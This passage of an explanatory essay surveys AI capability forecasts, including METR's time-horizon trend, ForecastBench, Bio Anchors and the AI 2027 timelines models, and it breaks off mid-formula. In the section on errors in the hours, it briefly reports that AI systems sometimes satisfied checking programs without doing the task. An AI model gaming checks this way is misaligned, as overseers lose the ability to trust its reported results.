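| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. The number of milestones reached doesn't show this by itself. Her probabilities imply five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly, and AI had reached three or four by then. Her estimate also depends on how close she thought AI was to the remaining milestones.

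The differences between fields are more informative. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 olympiad, and others had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but nobody had reported an AI planning a wedding. Because a system that could plan one would obviously make money, Cotra thinks its absence reflects weaknesses in reliability and judgment. She counted the mathematics paper as met "in spirit" but not clearly met, because people told her that AI systems couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write it. The Riemann proof later appeared without a paper explaining it, which is consistent with what they told her.

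She also admits that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. Real work often has no clear test of success, so a forecaster who extended her results to whole jobs would probably expect too much of AI too soon.

### Have AI systems matched the superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. In October 2025 the institute used trend extrapolation alone, drawing a straight line through the best models' scores over time. The line reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

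In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. By that assessment, the central forecast was about four months too late, and the actual date fell well within the forecast range. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and give forecasters less to look up.

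The evidence is too weak to support the blogger Scott Alexander's earlier declaration that AI superforecasters had arrived. Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15, so they may well be somewhat worse.

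The comparison also uses old human forecasts, since the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, and admits that this gets less reliable with time.

Another objection is that a system can score well on the market questions by staying close to the market's current price, which forecasters can see and which is already a good probability. More than four-fifths of the entries have done significantly worse than that price. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions without adding any information beyond the market price. The institute planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which would mean people and AI systems answering the same questions at the same time.

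## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

A benchmark stops being useful for extrapolation once AI systems get nearly everything right. The time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task an AI system can complete, has no fixed maximum because there are always longer tasks. It is also measured in hours of human work, which are easier to relate to jobs than a percentage score, and several forecasts of transformative AI start from it. Such a forecast can fail because progress slows down, because the measured horizon is too high or too low, or because progress on METR's tasks is a poor guide to when the forecast event will happen. People often argue about all of these at once, although the evidence that the trend is real is much better than the evidence that it predicts such events.

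### From human timings to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering and AI research. Each has written instructions and a program that checks the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version with 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a program that classifies data.

METR recruits software engineers to do the tasks and records how long they take, typically getting about four attempts at each task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. METR had no valid timing for 29 percent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

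Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR records how often the system succeeds and ignores how long it takes. It then fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable systems, and β measures how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. The left side is zero when p is 50 percent and 1.386 when p is 80 percent. Solving for t gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

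t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

If t is in minutes, a system with an α of 5.6 and a β of 0.7 has a 50 percent horizon of 256 minutes, a little over four hours, and an 80 percent horizon of 65 minutes. It still fails about one in ten tasks that take a person half an hour, and it completes about a fifth of those that take a person 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, points out that these horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system can work unattended.

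METR's 80 percent horizons have been about two doublings shorter than its 50 percent horizons, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that both were growing at the same rate. At the pace METR had measured by then, AI systems could do with 80 percent reliability the tasks that the best systems had done with 50 percent reliability about 14 months earlier.

Finally, METR plots each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it found the exponential growth in the data rather than assuming it.

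### Why the doubling time fell

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. It found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

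These two estimates cover different AI systems and different tasks. An earlier revision shows roughly how much each difference matters. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision. Its last column uses each new doubling time to project the horizon one year after Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 5.3 hours.

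| AI systems included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 nearly halves the doubling time on the old tasks, while changing the tasks shortens the later doubling times by about a fifth. The fall from seven months to 3.6 is therefore probably mostly a real acceleration. But the new tasks did make the line steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent. They barely change the 2019 row, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest systems. METR changed the tasks again for the November update, adding some that it estimates would take people far longer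 than any in the earlier set.

Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several other measures of AI capability too. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. This looks like a structural break, and a plausible cause is reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. If companies were expanding this training from a small base, progress could slow again once the training took up a large share of their computing budgets.

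The last column of the table also works as a small back-test. Faisal reports that by November 2026, recent systems including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly 40 hours. The trend since 2023 came very close to that figure, while the trend since 2019 gave half of it and the trend since 2024 gave more than twice as much.

Nobody could have known in January which starting year would work best. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls basing her year-end forecast on the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raising it to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.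 The November result is at the upper edge of her range, but it is only one outcome, and METR measured it with a different set of tasks.

### Extending the line to a working month

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target, then multiplies by the doubling time:

months = log₂(target / current) × doubling time

A working month is about 167 hours. A horizon of 16 hours, which was about as high as METR's earlier tasks could measure, is 3.4 doublings short of that. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out every system with a horizon above 16 hours when it fits its trend, following METR's own rule. Starting from the working week that METR reported in November leaves only 2.1 doublings. For 80 percent reliability, two doublings have to come off the starting point, which makes it about 10 hours:

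| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours, 50 percent success | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 hours, 80 percent success | 4.1 | 15 months | 28 months |

If the trend continued from November 2026 at the faster rate, AI systems would complete half of month-long tasks like METR's by mid-2027. At the slower rate, they would do so by early 2028, which is still before the end of the five years from 2025 within which Kwa and colleagues had expected it.

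### Errors in the hours

A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in late November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the calculation and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

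Such an error would not change the trend's growth rate, because it affects every system alike. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date of a month-long horizon by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If so, ordinary engineers would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, the newest systems would have longer horizons than reported, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. Estimating human times instead of measuring them could also skew the slope, in either direction. Measured times are scarcest for the long tasks, which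 are the ones used to gauge the newest systems' progress. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans make it equally harder for AI. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on held-out tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

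Some of the progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, was therefore less impressive than it looked. But the pace continued afterwards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and reaching a horizon of a working week by autumn 2026 took 5.3 doublings, or one roughly every four months.

AI systems also sometimes satisfy the checking program without doing the task. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the recorded successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A steady rate of cheating would only make the measured horizons too long, but if newer systems cheat more, progress would also look faster than it is.

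### Tasks that need judgment

METR's original tasks had to be checkable by a program, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A company can reward a model thousands of times for code that passes its tests, but it can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because a good choice may take months to succeed and people may disagree about whether it did. This is a mechanistic reason to expect METR's trend to outpace progress on other work. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the acceleration it found.

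METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that its original tasks all came from software and research. It looked for similar trends in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with weaker data. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

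For the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by such results on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards testing AI on them.

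AI is also improving at tasks that require judgment. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", while every model's designs a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR has only a few judgment tasks and no scale for them comparable to the time humans take, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

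OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that such figures contradict METR's chart. He compares 80 percent horizons on internal work with the horizons the same models would be expected to have on METR's tasks. The expected horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, whose internal figure Naam takes from a model card, the document Google publishes about a new model. For the best model available from any company on 1 September, he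 estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Faisal cites an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

Naam's figures for the long horizons in this comparison are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR didn't measure them. METR's November result suggests that the conversion overestimates horizons, at least for the best models. A 50 percent horizon of a working week corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about 10 hours, well under half of the 26.7 hours. OpenAI's 12 minutes is about one-fiftieth of 10 hours.

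Measuring at 80 percent success also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon on internal work was probably a little over two hours. If they were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, METR's figure of 40 hours is nearly twenty times as long. The gap is wider at 80 percent because success on OpenAI's tasks falls slowly with length, from 80 percent at 12 minutes to 46 percent at around three hours. Many of the failures must therefore have causes other than length.

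One possible cause is that some of the tasks were impossible as the researcher described them. If 10 percent of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, but on only 56 percent to reach 50 percent. If 20 percent are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80 percent horizon beyond the very shortest tasks. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. METR's tasks are much less likely to have this problem, because people have completed most of them.

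METR and OpenAI use different tasks and different criteria for success. METR gives every system the same self-contained tasks and scores the results with a program. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's figure covers work that its researchers chose to delegate. Its success rate and human times are both estimates. The human times may not be comparable either. METR's engineers come to a task fresh, while an OpenAI researcher who judges that a job would take two hours probably has in mind somebody who already knows the code, and the same job could take a newcomer a day.

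These differences make Naam's multiples unreliable as measures of error in METR's chart, which does not measure OpenAI's workload. But he is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a week of a researcher's job. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not necessarily conflict with the 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because the intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, and being able to do some tasks of a given length is a weaker standard than usually succeeding at them.

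### Whether real work follows the same trend

Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size for predicting when an event will happen. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they will stay about 18 months behind horizons on METR's tasks. If they double more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster growth. They rose from 23 to 46 percent in seven months, which adds 1.05 to the log-odds of success in the logistic formula. With a β of 0.7, as on METR's tasks, that means the horizon doubled every four to five months. With a β of about 0.4, which fits the slow decline in success on OpenAI's tasks, it doubled about every three months. Both findings can be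 correct if the agents improved mainly on longer tasks while still failing at many short ones.

Neither calculation holds the tasks constant. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of a given length have become harder, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved. Researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well, in which case the success rates would overstate the improvement.

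Even a month-long horizon on real research would not amount to transformative AI, which requires effects across the whole economy. Faster AI research is one step towards it, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of two. Outsiders can't check how METR reached this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also considered much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

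## Long-range AI forecasts built from mechanism and trend

To get a date for transformative AI from a trend in computing power or task length, a forecaster has to know what level is enough. Some forecasters have estimated that level from the human brain, and others from a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Nobody can check their dates yet, but data have shown some of their inputs to be wrong, and the dates have moved by years as a result.

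### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, from 2020, treats the arrival of transformative AI as a matter of distance and speed. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra estimated how much computation a transformative system would need and how quickly effective compute was growing. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, so it doubles when a developer uses twice as many chips or finds a method that needs half as many. If it multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

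T = log(C₁ / C₀) / log(g)

where C₀ is the effective compute behind today's best system and C₁ is the amount required.

Cotra could estimate g from trends, but nobody knew C₁, so she took several estimates from biology and gave each a weight. The central ones start from the computing capacity of the human brain. They also depend on how far ahead the system has to learn to plan, which Cotra varied from seconds to years. In her model, training computation is proportional to this time, so going from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The most extreme estimate is all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

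The median date in Bio Anchors was 2053, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. By early 2026, Alexander writes, most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

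### How fast effective compute grew

In 2025 John Crox published a report card that compared the inputs to Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but in Epoch's data it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, though they did not account for training runs getting longer. Their main error was that they expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30 percent a year, when it tripled every year.

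Alexander puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow that much if the forecaster corrects one part of the growth rate or both:

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
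| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the original rate gives a date of about 2042 and the corrected one about 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once AI took up a noticeable share of the economy.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative system that didn't exist. Her figure of 30 percent a year amounts to a halving every 32 months, compared with every seven or eight months in the later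 estimate.

Cotra's adjustment therefore made the forecast worse, but it accounts for only about a third of the error in the algorithm rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the trend she extrapolated, which was real but based on an unsuitable indicator. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

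When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. The match is weaker support than it sounds, because forecasters in 2026 have watched the same fast growth and some built their own models on Davidson's. The corrected inputs also come from the years after 2020, so the exercise shows what the model would have predicted for someone who already knew the trends.

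### How the early objections fared

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he doubted that the anchors had any connection to the computation AI would need, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, because larger training runs have kept producing better systems at a fairly predictable rate. The best candidate for such a change is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Yudkowsky's defenders say this is exactly what he meant, since it brought a large improvement without the usual hundredfold increase in training computation. Alexander considers it too small to count. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody agreed beforehand on how big a change would qualify.

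Yudkowsky did better on the date. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. AI would therefore arrive sooner than Cotra's report said, whether or not existing methods were that slow. So far, though, existing methods have produced results faster than Cotra expected.

A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that, beneath all the biology, the forecast depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. With enough growth in computing, developers would eventually reach any anchor, even an absurd one. Moore's law wasn't what went wrong, but Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and had mentioned the algorithm figure in passing as another reason for doubt.

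Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's report was overconfident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for quantities such as the halving time for algorithms. He also expected algorithms to improve faster, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. I find nothing in the arithmetic that answers his main point well.

 

The forecast divides the whole distance, twelve orders of magnitude, by the growth rate, so an error in the rate affects all twelve. At the original rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, while misjudging algorithms moved it by about nine years. The report gave less than a 10 percent chance of a date as early as people's current median.

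Critics replied to Alexander in 2026 that he had been too kind. They argued that Cotra got the hard part, estimating the requirement, badly wrong, and that extending the trends was easy by comparison. Alexander's defence was that the very high and very low anchors cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that plans over hours or days. The critics answered that averaging helps with random errors but can't correct a method that produced the nematode anchor.

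They are right about averaging, but it is too early to say the requirement was wrong. Nobody can confirm an anchor until a transformative system exists and its developers know what it took to train. Until then, evidence can only count against the low anchors, if developers train a system with as much effective compute as an anchor specifies and it isn't transformative. At 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute rose by about six orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026, so an anchor twelve orders above GPT-3 remains untested.

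### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Scott Alexander helped write it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They considered 2027 plausible, but their median forecasts were later. On the group's blog, Kokotajlo gives his median as 2028 and Lifland's as the early 2030s.

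The supporting model replaced the brain with METR's time horizon. It asked when a company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version extended the 80 percent horizon until it reached a length that the authors thought sufficient. They gave a probability of about 45 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, n doublings take

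T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 10 · T₀. The authors set T₀ at 4.5 months, which makes the horizon infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Growth in horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
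|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to one working month | 203 months | 45 months |

Starting from a system 60 billion times worse delays the result by only about 16 months, so the result depends mostly on the shape of the curve. A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model on these grounds in June 2025. He also showed that a different accelerating curve fitted METR's 11 data points equally well but reached a horizon of only a few months by 2030. In the second version of the model, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on the benchmark RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment.

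AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that intuition with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. It accepted that the code miscalculated AI's effect on the pace of research, a bug that made a nine-month difference. After all the corrections from titotal and another critic, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

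But they kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and that the trend can reach infinity with finite effective compute only if it accelerates. A commenter on their blog objected that a superhuman coder needs only a horizon longer than a human career, which a steady exponential would reach. Even if the horizon does have to become infinite, their argument doesn't establish that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, or that the acceleration had begun by 2025. METR's measured doubling time has fallen since then, but a single structural break in 2024 could also explain that.

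### Three revisions

The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding.

The new model represents the feedback from AI to AI research explicitly. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. Better software improves the AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, but further improvements also get harder to find. With other inputs fixed, the growth rate of S is roughly proportional to

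S^(m − β)

where m measures how quickly research taste improves with effective compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If m is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits. If it is smaller, the feedback fades. Lifland's settings gave a 38 percent chance that m was larger. Nobody had good measurements of either number.

The model had 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one of them alone could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, the question titotal had raised. The simpler model has eight parameters.

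In spring 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and newer systems kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon that he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The faster trend mattered more than this change in judgment. A working year was about ten doublings away, so saving 1.5 months on each brings the date forward by 15 months, while lowering the requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. (Both effects are smaller if the curve accelerates.)

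By August the authors were looking for something better than time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They added company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred uplift, and assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is U₀ now and coding automation needs U₁, the wait is

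months = log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months. The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and 4 gives 13. The forecast dates moved only slightly in this update.

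| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main input behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI before full automation |
| Spring 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Coding uplift and revenue |
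| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. AI's contribution to research speed lagged the scenario much more than the other measures did. In November, new evidence about that contribution moved the forecasts earlier again.

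### Acceleration at Anthropic

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that researchers from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous rate on well-defined tasks. They ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

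The factor of two could easily be wrong. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models and on evidence METR saw but couldn't publish.

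If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of much more than two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through both computation and algorithms, and AI is speeding up only algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's figures, computation adds 1.28 a year to the logarithm of effective compute and algorithms add 1.10, for a total of 2.38. Doubling that total while computation grows as before would require 3.48 from algorithms, about 3.2 times their old rate. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 for uncertainty.

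Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold increase in progress requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises the requirement to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate, although the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work. Cotra's result also depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally. A threefold increase in progress would take about five times the labour if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, and 27 times if it mattered half as much.

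Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reached similar dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

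They took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what 80 percent of a doubling comes to on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They kept the model, threw out the simulated histories that didn't match the new figure, and compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

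| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching histories only | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

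The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, since most depend on what Anthropic measured or its staff reported. Discarding the other histories also treats 1.7 as known. When a model gives a reading less than a 4 percent chance, either the model or the reading may be wrong. METR's lower figure of 1.4 would put AI's contribution at about 1.3, and many of the discarded histories would no longer be ruled out. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration and reached no firm conclusion, so they have changed the forecast without knowing which input to correct.

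Naam draws the opposite conclusion from company data. He calculates that the 80 percent horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own research tasks and 114 times as long as Google's. Like his criticism of METR's chart, this comparison relies on mismatched tasks. But METR's finding is mostly about tasks with clear answers, and if AI improves more slowly at the rest of research, that work could hold back the acceleration before a company can do without human researchers.

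The forecast for 2027 can at least be checked soon. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the forecasters are calling for a pause. So if no superhuman AI researcher appears by the end of that year, people may still disagree about whether the model was wrong.

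## What theory and experiment say about combining forecasts

Someone with several forecasts of the same quantity can pick one or combine them, and combining usually works better. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of the actual weight, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their mistakes cancelled. But forecasters who have all studied the same charts tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

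### The best weights for two forecasts

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts whose errors average zero. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, counts their paper among the first to give a general model for doing this. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors and ρ the correlation between those errors. If the first forecast gets weight w₁ and the second gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

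w₁²σ₁² + (1 − w₁)²σ₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

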